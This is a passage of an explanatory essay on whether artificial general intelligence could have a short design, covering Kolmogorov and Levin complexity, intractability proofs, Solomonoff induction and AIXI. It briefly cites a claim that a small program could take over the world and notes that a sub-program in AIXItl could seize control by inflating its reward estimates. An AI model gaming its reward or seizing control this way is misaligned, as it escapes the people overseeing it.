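# Is there a simple design for artificial general intelligence, or must it be built up from many parts?

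## The question, and how the length of a design is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and carry out more or less any intellectual task a person can. Researchers disagree about what its design would look like. Some expect a fairly short program that learns nearly everything it knows. Others expect an enormous collection of separate mechanisms that people will have to invent one at a time and fit together over decades. The disagreement is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Both options appear in the essay where the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think.

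Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced that question with a game in which a human questioner exchanges written messages with a machine and a person, and the machine does well if the questioner often cannot tell which is which. He wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play took more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, half of what he estimated for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that about sixty people working at his pace for fifty years might fill this storage, if none of their work was thrown away. His arithmetic is right if they also work every day, since sixty people would then write 60,000 digits a day, which is 21.9 million a year and 1.095 billion in fifty years.

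Turing proposed a quicker method, which was to write a program for a child's mind and then teach it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be simple enough to program easily. He did not expect anyone to get this "child machine" right at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again, much as evolution does with hereditary material. He expected this to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

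Turing offered little evidence that the mechanism is small. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also left open how much to build in. The child machine could be as simple as possible, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference, in which case definitions and propositions would take up most of its memory.

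### Two positions

The video-game programmer John Carmack, who left Meta to work on AGI, is among the more confident believers in a compact design, meaning a short starting program that produces general intelligence when given data and computing power. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview from early 2023, he predicted that the source code for AGI would be "a few tens of thousands of lines", which one person could write. By his count, the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines. Voice assistants at the time, by contrast, had thousands of programmers adding one capability after another. Carmack thought this work had commercial value but would never lead to an agent that can learn any task a human can.

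People on the other side think building AGI is more like a vast engineering project than an open problem in mathematics. They expect a kludge, a working system of many separately added parts with no short description that explains them all. In a blunt version of this view, a general intelligence consists of thousands to millions of "narrow" components, each good at one thing such as playing chess, walking or booking a flight, and its source code is too complex for a few people to hold in their heads. They cite the human brain as a precedent, arguing that a person feels like one flexible thinker but is really a bundle of specialised modules. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held a similar view.

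An obvious objection to the kludge view is that narrow skills do not simply add up to general intelligence. A thousand animal species may have a thousand remarkable abilities, but it is hard to see how pooling them would amount to the ability to learn to read. Defenders of the kludge reply that it depends on how the parts work together, and that natural selection, which has no intelligence of its own, found an arrangement that works. That is a fair reply, but the dispute is then about the arrangement. A general rule that makes the parts cooperate would start to look like a compact design, whereas the kludge view stands if every join between two parts needs its own fix.

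Many people hold views somewhere in between. In "Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?", an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen points out that only a foolish optimist in the sixteenth century would have expected a few principles to explain the planets, comets and stars. Newton's theory of gravitation later explained all of them, and the tides as well. Nielsen thinks researchers should work as though a simple algorithm for intelligence exists, but he does not believe anyone will ever find a really short one, by which he means up to a thousand lines of code. Carmack's figure of tens of thousands of lines is consistent with this view. Both men measure length in lines of code, which is a poor unit because one line can hold a single addition or a call to a million-line library.

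### Kolmogorov complexity

Mathematicians have a better unit. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed reference computer. In symbols, for a reference computer $U$ and a string of digits $x$,

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, according to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. The definition covers anything that a computer can store as a string, which includes programs.

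The program "print 01 half a million times" produces a string of a million alternating binary digits, 010101 and so on. The instruction to repeat has a fixed length and the number 500,000 takes 19 binary digits, so the program is tiny next to its output. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that the description of such a string lengthens by about the logarithm of the number of repetitions. Doubling the length of the string therefore adds roughly one bit to the program.

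The other string records a million coin flips. A program can always print it by quoting it in full, which takes a million bits and a little overhead. Almost certainly, no program can do it in many fewer bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of this length but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^20, or about one in a million, has a program that saves more than twenty bits. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the general rule that at least a fraction $1-2^{-c}$ of all strings of $n$ bits have a complexity of at least $n-c$.

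For AGI, the design being measured is a program, and many different programs might qualify. The relevant length is that of the shortest program that would count as generally intelligent. A particular intelligent system may be far more complex than that minimum, so even if the human brain were extremely complex, that would not by itself show that every intelligence has to be.

### The choice of reference computer

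The definition relies on a fixed computer, and a program that is short in one language can be long in another, but Kolmogorov's fundamental theorem (now usually called the invariance theorem) limits how much the choice of language affects the measure. Suppose someone has a short LISP program and a machine that only runs Python. They can write a LISP interpreter in Python and put it in front of the program. The Python complexity of any string is therefore at most its LISP complexity plus the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. As Bédard puts it for these two languages, one constant bounds the difference between the two measures for every string, and for long enough strings the constant stops mattering.

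The theorem holds only for machines that the literature calls "optimal", and mathematicians choose the reference computer from among those. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a computer that isn't optimal because it runs a program properly only when the program appears twice in a row. This computer can still compute anything computable, but every complexity on it is doubled, so the difference from the original complexity keeps growing and no constant can bound it.

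Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, supposed that reasonable choices of computer would give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If so, a text as long as *War and Peace* has nearly the same complexity on any reasonable computer. He gave no proof, and the theorem puts no upper limit on the constant. For short objects, the constant can be larger than the complexity being measured. Vitányi objects that a popular method for estimating the complexity of very short strings reports values below about 20 bits while neglecting a constant much larger than 100 bits.

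The same problem arises with AGI, at a larger scale. At forty characters to the line and eight bits to the character, Carmack's thirty thousand lines of code come to about ten million bits before compression, a hundredth of Turing's 10^9. Suppose the language and libraries underneath the code take another ten million bits. That is a negligible one per cent of Turing's figure, but it doubles the total for Carmack's program, and it is some thirty times the length of Nielsen's thousand lines, which come to about 320,000 bits. Carmack mentions that the few thousand lines behind systems such as the language model GPT-3 sit on top of a big supporting framework. Much of such a framework has nothing to do with the program, so a fair measure counts only the parts the program uses.

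The question becomes meaningless if any reference computer is allowed. An engineer could build a computer with a finished AGI wired into it and a one-bit instruction that starts it, and on that computer general intelligence would have a complexity of one bit. So the reference computer has to be an ordinary one, chosen without intelligence in mind.

### Upper bounds without lower bounds

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that such a program exists and that, together with a simple search routine, it takes 100,000 bits. The combined program could go through all strings in order until it found one whose complexity is above a million bits, and then print that string. Specifying the number one million takes about 41 more bits in the coding that Bédard uses. A program of about 100,041 bits would then print a string that, by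 assumption, no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The argument resembles Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen syllables.

The length of the shortest program that prints a string can be approximated from above. One runs all programs up to the length of the string plus a small constant, each for a few steps, then for a few steps more, and so on. Whenever a program prints the string and stops, its length becomes the new upper bound if it is lower than the old one. The bound can only fall, and in the limit it reaches the true value. But nobody can tell when it has done so, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can decide whether it will ever finish (the halting problem). Vitányi adds that however long one waits, the estimate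 is still too high for infinitely many strings. Ordinary file compressors also give upper bounds. He assumes that these are reasonably close for everyday data, which rarely contain something like the digits of π, which look random but come from a short program.

The two positions carry unequal burdens of proof. A short program that turned out to be generally intelligent would prove that a simple design exists, but however many searches fail, there may still be a short program that nobody has found. Turing gave an example of how hard it can be to infer a short program from its behaviour. He set up a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next. Complicated behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a complicated source. To show that AGI needs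 a long program, someone would need an argument about intelligence in particular.

### Starting program, learned content and computing time

Turing's two proposals measure different things. His 10^9 digits are the storage of a machine that can already play the imitation game, including its knowledge of subjects such as the weather and the rules of cricket. The child machine is only what exists before teaching begins. Much confusion about whether intelligence is "simple" comes from conflating these, so it helps to distinguish the starting program from the learned content. The starting program is everything a system has before it learns: code, architecture and innate settings. The learned content is what it stores from training or experience.

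The theory has an exact rule for dividing up the total. Write $p$ for the starting program and $w$ for the learned content. The chain rule, which Bédard sets out, then says

$$K(p,w) = K(p) + K(w \mid p^*) + O(1),$$

where $p^*$ is the shortest description of the starting program, $K(w \mid p^*)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $w$ when it has $p^*$ to work from, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on either. A compact design needs the term $K(p)$ to be small. The other term can be as large as it likes.

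If the system learns from a body of text, the extra bits in $K(w \mid p^*)$ come from the text and any random choices made during learning, and cannot exceed the information those contain. Turing described a version of this limit. If a pupil receives only rewards and punishments from its teacher, the amount of information it receives is, roughly, at most the number of rewards and punishments. At one yes-or-no signal a second, 10^9 binary digits would take almost 32 years nonstop. Turing concluded that the machine needs some other channel, such as language.

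Other learned content takes up a lot of room but contains hardly any new information. A program given only the rules of a board game might improve by playing against itself and, after a month, hold a table of billions of digits. But anyone with the program and a record of its random choices can reproduce the table by running the program again. The month of play therefore supplied computing time and added very little complexity to a program that was short to begin with.

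Kolmogorov complexity does not account for computing time. Kolmogorov called this an important disadvantage of his definition, because a very short program may produce an object only after a computation of "thoroughly unreal duration". He suggested a second measure, $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ within a permitted difficulty $t$. As $t$ increases, $K^t$ falls towards plain $K$. The two measures can differ greatly, as in chess. A program that plays perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game fits on a page, but no computer anyone could build could finish calculating the first move. A strong program that answers within a minute needs either more code or a large store of learned content.

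A claim that AGI has a short design is therefore incomplete without limits on the data and computing the design may use. If computing is unlimited, a short design is easy to write. For actual machines, the dispute is about how long a starting program must be to work with the data and computers people can get.

### What depends on the answer

If a compact design exists and its discoverer can run it straight away, AGI could arrive suddenly and from a small group, perhaps from one person, which is the bet behind Carmack's company. A kludge would take large organisations a long time, and outsiders would see it coming as it gained one ability after another. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) links the simplicity of intelligence to how much warning the world would get. But the wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* points out that progress would be gradual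 even with a short design if people discovered everything important about intelligence early and still lacked the computing power to run it cheaply. The advantage would then go to whoever owns the computers. The page also mentions that evolution found human intelligence by blind search, so a machine-learning system might find a compact design before any researcher understands it.

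## What "simple" can mean, and cases that separate the meanings

Calling a design for intelligence simple can mean any of five things: its program is short, it uses one method rather than an ensemble of special ones, people can understand how it works, it is easy to find, or it takes little computation to run. Carmack's bet needs at least three of these to be true, because the code has to be short, a small group has to be able to find it, and it has to run on computers the group can afford. A few odd programs show that a design can easily be simple in one sense but not in another.

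### Programs that contain an intelligence

It is possible to write a program that runs every possible program, taking turns among them and adding new ones as it goes. A student could write it in an afternoon and explain it in a minute. If any program is generally intelligent, this one will eventually run it. But this is useless, because nobody can tell which of the running programs is the intelligent one.

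Pointing to the right one costs about as many bits as writing it out. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, lists the general rule, which holds up to a constant for any computable function $f$:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f).$$

Let $x$ be a position in the list of programs, and let $f$ be the short procedure that fetches the program at that position. If the intelligent program has a complexity of ten million bits, then $K(x)$ must be at least ten million bits minus the small number of bits needed to describe $f$. The position is therefore a number with about ten million binary digits that nobody can compress much. The list does contain an AGI, but specifying where it is takes about as much information as describing the program directly.

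A simulation of physics in which life evolves could also be short, if the laws and starting conditions are simple and a random-number generator can stand in for chance. Picking out a creature takes far fewer bits here. A universe about the size of the observable one has a volume of roughly 10^81 cubic metres and an age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds, so about 330 bits can pick out one cubic metre at one second. If an intelligent creature is there, the program plus those 330 bits is a short description of it. But running the program would take an enormous amount of computation, because it simulates billions of years of particles, nearly all of them irrelevant to the creature.

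A lookup table that listed every possible conversation of a thousand characters, with a sensible reply to each, would have the opposite problem. Anyone could understand how it works, and each answer would take a single lookup. But 26 letters and a space allow 27^1000 conversations of that length, or about 10^1431, which is too many to store, let alone write replies for. Despite its size, the table need not be complex, since a far shorter program may have chosen all the replies, as with the table that a self-taught board-game program builds up. Someone who fully understood the lookup would still not know why the replies are sensible.

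Coin flips show that complexity is different from difficulty. Almost every string of a million flips is incompressible, so anyone with a coin can produce a highly complex object. A secret key of 256 flips that encrypts a hard disk is short and easy to use, but practically impossible for anyone else to find, because only one key opens the disk. The difficulty of a random search depends on what fraction of the candidates work. If one in every $2^k$ programs of a given length were generally intelligent, someone trying them at random would need about $2^k$ attempts, whatever the length. Many different programs would presumably qualify as AGI, but nobody knows what fraction would.

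### One method or an ensemble

Some people who ask whether general intelligence is "compact" mean non-composite. In their sense, intelligence is compact if real-world problems can be solved by efficient universal methods that aren't assembled from many narrow optimisers, each suited to one kind of problem. They deny that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is compact, even though its description is very short. This is presumably because AIXI weighs every possible program, which makes it about as large an ensemble as anyone could imagine. "Non-composite" is the better word for this property, since "compact" describes a design's length.

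If a single method does all the predicting, improving it improves predictions in every field, including new ones. With an ensemble, developers would have to improve predictions one field at a time. Those who draw this distinction conclude that making an AI smarter would bring much less benefit in the ensemble case, and that any rapid takeoff in AI capabilities would be slower. They tentatively expect the ensemble case, because people seem to get good at new tasks by growing specialised circuits for them.

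Critics object that this leaves out a third kind of agent, one with a general process that builds special-purpose processes. Improving the general process improves everything it builds from then on, even if each special-purpose process serves a single field. The reply was that such an agent would learn new fields faster but wouldn't automatically get better at the fields it already knows. That is correct, but it matters less for a machine than for a person, because an AI with a better learning process can study its old fields again, and many copies can study different fields at the same time.

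A single method doesn't guarantee transfer either. Part of being good at chess is knowing particular arrangements of chess pieces, which doesn't help in the board game Go, however it was learned. So a failure of transfer is weak evidence for an ensemble. An inability to learn tasks far from anything the existing modules cover is better evidence, because it would point to a fixed set of parts. Humans are somewhere in between.

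Those who think general intelligence needs an ensemble of methods also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The standard reply is that real-world problems all have a certain structure. But a single method may not be able to exploit that structure. One critic imagined a nearly flat plain with a hundred very tall spikes. A searcher can gain a lot there, but only by finding each spike and dealing with it separately. A searcher has less to gain on a broad hill covered in random bumps, but the best method there is simple because it only has to model the hill.

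### Specifying a mind and understanding it

The essay *general intelligence is not that definite* claims that some thousand-line Python program, started on a 2024 laptop with internet access, would set off a process that fairly quickly takes over the world. Its author is "pretty sure" of this, but the essay gives no evidence. Its main argument is that such a program wouldn't bring much understanding anyway. Anyone can specify a cube, but few people see at once that its rotations match the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals. Likewise, someone could know the laws and starting state of a universe without understanding the life that arises in it.

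The gap is widest, according to the essay, for things that keep reprogramming themselves, as people do when they invent words, mathematical concepts and scientific methods. A system with a fixed, fully understood way of thinking would probably make no progress unless it had more computing power than could fit in the galaxy. If a system can find new ways of thinking, understanding its starting program isn't enough to understand the system. The essay also rejects describing a practical mind as a "computable approximation" of AIXI. It compares this to describing a mathematician as an approximation of a search through all proofs, which leaves out nearly everything the mathematician does.

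*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the more hopeful view that people can understand intelligence in principle. It compares intelligence to fire, which burned in similar ways in many places long before anyone knew why, a sign that there was something to understand. Human intelligence is similarly regular, since much the same genes produced the brains that chipped handaxes and the brains that invented nuclear reactors, without a special "reactor" area. The page also points to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose hand-written code people understand completely. It concedes that a large language model might have no complete and short description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread across a thousand places inside it.

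Much of this is compatible with the essay. Chemists understand fire even though they can't predict which ember will float off first, and the essay is mostly about unpredictable details like that. The handaxe argument is good evidence that some general ability exists, but it doesn't show whether that ability has a short description. Deep Blue is also an awkward example, because it only plays chess.

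A mind can also have a great deal of structure without high Kolmogorov complexity. Some people who expect AGI to need many more ideas call minds the most structurally rich things. They still accept that a brain has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the organism it belongs to, and that the aspects relevant to thinking are presumably simpler still. But they doubt that people will find such an object without first having the right ideas. Similarly, Craig Venter's team made a partly synthetic life form, but creating a living thing from scratch, without copying DNA sequences from nature, would be much harder.

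But AI developers aren't working from scratch. They have training data, and learning processes have already produced structure out of proportion to what their designers understood. The sceptics answer that human text is a poor guide to how thinking works, much as commodity prices are a poor guide to the inside of a metal-casting machine. At this stage the two sides disagree about how hard the program is to find, not about how long it is.

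### Levin complexity

The mathematician Leonid Levin defined a measure that adds running time to length. In Hutter's notation it is

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log \mathrm{time}(p) : U(p) = x \,\},$$

where $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits and the logarithm is to base 2. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is computable.

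These two things are added because their sum gives a useful order for search. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, considers problems where a fast program can check a proposed solution. He states that trying candidates in order of increasing $Kt$, rather than length, solves any such problem as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor.

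Hutter introduces the method (now called Levin search) with two algorithms. Running both side by side and stopping at the first answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does this with all programs at once, giving a program of length $l$ a share $2^{-l}$ of the time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version for an ordinary computer. It starts with a budget of $t = 2$ and doubles it every round. In each round it runs every program of up to $\log t$ bits, shortest first, for at most $t \cdot 2^{-l}$ steps. A ten-bit program gets its first step when $t$ reaches 1,024. If it needs a thousand steps to solve the problem, it finishes when $t$ is about a million.

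Levin search improves on the program that runs everything because its checking procedure identifies a program that solves the problem, which saves the bits needed to specify one. But each bit saved doubles the search time, giving a factor of $2^{l(p)}$ for a program of $l(p)$ bits. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* says this factor "somewhat limits" the method, which understates the problem. If a program of only 100 bits solves a problem in a millisecond, the search would need about 10^27 seconds, or 40 billion billion years, to solve it.

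Levin complexity therefore measures how hard something is to find by blind search, and it barely reflects how much computation a program needs to run. No computer will ever complete 10^120 steps, but a computation of that length adds only about 400 bits to $Kt$, compared with the ten million bits of Carmack's code. Blind search would take around $2^{320,000}$ steps to find even Nielsen's thousand lines, which come to 320,000 bits before compression. Programmers often write a thousand lines because they don't search blindly.

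### The argument that AGI is intractable to find

One argument uses Levin complexity to conclude that people cannot design AGI from scratch at all. It has five steps.

1. An AGI would be a kind of magic wand, because its owner could hand it any problem. Mathematics seems to rule out tools that are too good to be true. For example, a fast method for any one "NP-complete" problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has found one. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction, becomes computable when it considers only programs that finish within a time limit $T$, but the cost then grows like $2^T$.
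2. Human brains presumably contain no magic, so intelligence must be a matter of degree. Some metric could score every program for intelligence, and designing an AGI would mean searching for a program with a high score.
3. By analogy with NP-complete problems, the time this search takes grows exponentially with the length of the program. Intelligent programs also have a high Levin complexity, so finding one is intractable.
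4. Evolution had limited resources too, so its success must have been an extraordinary piece of luck. In an infinite universe such luck occurs somewhere, and only in those places is anyone around to notice. Human existence is then a selection effect and no evidence that the search is easy.
5. The luck was needed for one "hard" module of the mind, and ordinary natural selection could improve the rest. Anyone who wants a superhuman intelligence must copy the hard module from the brain and can only improve what surrounds it.

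The proposer called the links to NP-completeness suggestive rather than conclusive, and later described the treatment of selection effects as badly oversimplified. The weak point is the move from the second step to the third, because such hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about a related argument, uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities and is NP-hard. People have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An AGI project likewise needs a program that is good enough, not the most intelligent one of its length. The proposer largely accepted this, but maintained that a proof of hardness would still be some evidence. For some problems,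 even a rough approximation is intractable if the standard conjectures hold.

Levin complexity adds little to the argument either. The logarithm of a program's running time is negligible next to the length of any sizeable program, so saying that AGI has high Levin complexity amounts to saying that it is a long program. Long objects can be easy to produce, as a long series of coin flips is. One critic also suggested a loophole in which a short program prints another short program that searches for an AGI only when somebody first switches it on. The proposer replied that a machine with such a long start-up wouldn't count as intelligent. That seems right, but it limits the argument to AGI that runs with little computation.

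The appeal to luck in the fourth step also has a drawback. Evolution is the obvious counterexample to the claim that the search is intractable, but once the selection effect explains it away, no fact about evolution's success can count against the claim. The case for the claim then rests on the analogy with NP-complete problems. And even if the hard module arose by a fluke, every human embryo builds a brain from a similar set of genes, and researchers can study a process that repeats so reliably.

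In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues presented a later version as a formal proof. Their "Ingenia theorem" states that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. The task is to find an algorithm, with a description no longer than a given limit, that chooses human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They argued that anyone who could do this could also distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts noticeably better than guessing, a problem already known to be intractable.

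Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof only works if the data may follow almost any distribution. Human behaviour is more constrained than that. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves. The same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which neural networks have done since 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy adds that practical learning systems have built-in biases that suit some kinds of data, as convolutional networks suit images, so a result about blind search wouldn't establish what they can learn. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. ImageNet is also a counterexample to the older argument, because training searches an enormous space of programs and finds long ones that work.

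Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call AGI mathematically impossible. They consider human beings complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, whether or not it runs on a computer, and they attribute much of the recent rise in AI test scores to contaminated training data and flawed tests. If they are right, no design for AGI exists, short or long. But building something that can do what people do may not require an accurate model of a person, since evolution produced people without using any model.

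### Realists and pluralists

Some of these disagreements stem from whether "intelligence" refers to one thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions that researchers hold, often without saying so. Realists believe that a single universal process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover this process, and that it makes sense to rank systems by how well they approximate it. Pluralists believe that there are many processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in the environment and history that shaped it, and that ranking an octopus against a chatbot is meaningless.

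A typical realist yardstick is the score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed for an agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent does in environment $\mu$, and $w_\mu$ is the weight of that environment. The sum makes sense only if success in one environment is comparable with success in another, which pluralists deny.

Pluralists' favourite counterexamples are animals. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled, which works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest. Realists reply that ants and people both approximate a solution to the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that scientists impose the description "path planning" from outside, and that the ants are merely doing something that happened to keep their ancestors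 alive. Octopuses do much of their neural processing in their arms. Pluralists conclude that there is no central algorithm to extract, while realists say that a single computation can be spread over several places.

Realists and pluralists also interpret AI progress differently. When larger models improve steadily on many tasks, realists see convergence on a universal algorithm, while pluralists see developers getting better at making models do well on tests designed around human abilities. Many researchers combine the two views, for example by believing in a universal process but testing each skill separately because no universal test is available yet.

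Pluralism about intelligence is hard to hold consistently. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every strategy that lets a species survive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. The question about AGI mostly avoids this problem because AGI is defined in terms of tasks that people can learn, and those tasks provide a common measure even if it isn't a measure of intelligence in general.

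Neither realism nor pluralism settles how long the design must be. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realists require all intelligent behaviour to pursue the same abstract objective, but don't require every system to use the same algorithms. A kludge of a million parts might pursue that objective better than anything else, so a realist can consistently expect AGI to take decades of piecemeal work. A pluralist can also consistently expect a short program for each ability, or even one short program that learns all the abilities on the human list.

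## Short programs that would be intelligent with unlimited computing

The strongest theoretical argument for a short design is that mathematicians have already written down two. Ray Solomonoff published an ideal method of prediction in 1964, and Marcus Hutter extended it into an ideal agent in the late 1990s. Each can be defined in a line or two. No real computer can run either one, so the argument's value depends on how much longer a design must be to work with limited computing.

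### Solomonoff induction

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the method to two conflicting pieces of advice. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, while William of Occam advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff kept them all but gave the simpler ones more weight. Each of his theories is a computer program that serves as a complete hypothesis about where the data come from.

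Suppose the data are binary digits. The method starts with every program for a fixed reference computer, and a program of $l$ bits gets the weight $2^{-l}$, which is the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. As digits arrive, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with them. It then compares the weight of the surviving programs that print 0 next with the weight of those that print 1. In symbols, the weight behind a string $x$ is

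$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $x*$ means any output that begins with $x$. The predicted probability that the digit $a$ comes next is $M(xa)/M(x)$.

Here is a toy version with only three programs, and with lengths made up for the purpose. The weights are in units of $2^{-13}$.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 8 bits | 32 | 000000... |
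| Repeat 01 | 10 bits | 8 | 010101... |
| Repeat 01011 | 13 bits | 1 | 010110... |

All three programs print 0 first. "Print 0 forever" has 32 of the 41 units of weight, so the method gives a second 0 a probability of 78%. If the second digit is 1 instead, that program is ruled out, and the other two both print 0 and 1 next. They print different fifth digits, and the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9, or 89%. If the fifth digit is 0, only "repeat 01" is left, and the method is certain of every later digit. In the full version, infinitely many longer programs also fit the digits, so the method is never completely certain. But *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) notes that the shortest remaining program usually supplies most of the total weight.

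The weights also limit the number of mistakes. Suppose a program of $N$ bits generates the data, and the method always guesses the digit with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so after $m$ mistakes at most $2^{-m}$ is left. The true program has weight $2^{-N}$ and is never eliminated, so $m$ can't be greater than $N$. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that generates an endless film, where the number of wrong guesses is still no more than the length of the program. *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out a weakness of this result, which is that it doesn't show when the mistakes will happen. The last one could come after a very long run of correct predictions.

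If the source $\mu$ involves chance, nobody can predict every digit, but the method's probabilities still approach the true ones. Solomonoff's bound is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{a}\big(M(a \mid x_{<t})-\mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}$ is an average over the data that the source might produce. The left side adds up squared errors over an infinite future, and the right side is about 0.69 times the complexity of the source. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693. If the method says 80% where the truth is 90%, that step adds 0.02 to the total, since both digits' probabilities are off by 0.1. Errors of that size can therefore happen at most about 35,000 times on average, however long the data go on.

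This holds for every computable source at once, without any knowledge of the subject. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, calls this kind of property "universal reliability", meaning that the method does not do much worse than someone who knew the true source. But nobody can compute $M$ exactly, because of the halting problem. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a computable version that only considers programs of at most $L$ bits and stops each after $s$ steps. A programmer could write it in a page or two, as a loop over all strings of up to $L$ bits. This version is much less general than $M$, and Shane Legg proved that computable predictors must become complex as they become more general.

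### AIXI

Solomonoff's method makes predictions but takes no actions. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) contrasts predicting the planets, which move the same way whatever anyone predicts, with playing chess, where a player's moves change what happens next. Hutter's agent AIXI handles the second kind of problem. At each step $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and output percepts.

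AIXI considers every possible future up to the end of its life. It weighs each future by the programs that have reproduced everything so far and would go on to produce that future. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will choose by the same rule later on. For a life of $m$ steps in which all rewards count equally, the rule is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}*}2^{-|p|}.$$

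The sum on the far right is Solomonoff's weighting again. The bracket adds up the rewards of one future. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses its actions but has to average over the world's responses.

For example, suppose one step is left and only two programs remain, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits, which gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. In the shorter program, the left lever pays 0.1 and the right lever pays nothing. In the longer one, the right lever pays 1 and the left lever pays nothing. The left lever is worth 0.08 on average and the right lever 0.2, so AIXI pulls the right lever, even though the program in which it pays is only a quarter as likely as the other. The formula handles this trade-off without a separate rule for taking chances.

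AIXI's formula does not refer to chess, language or physics. Legg reports Hutter's proof that the behaviour of such agents converges to the optimum wherever a general agent can achieve this. AIXI's description is short, whether or not its enormous collection of programs makes it an ensemble. AIXI is the best evidence that general intelligence has low Kolmogorov complexity when computing is unlimited. But Legg admits that nobody has shown that AIXI learns quickly in general, and that such a result is impossible in some settings.

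### The cost of computing

Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, counting only programs that it has proved never overestimate their reward. Without the proofs, a program could control AIXItl's actions just by outputting a very high estimate.

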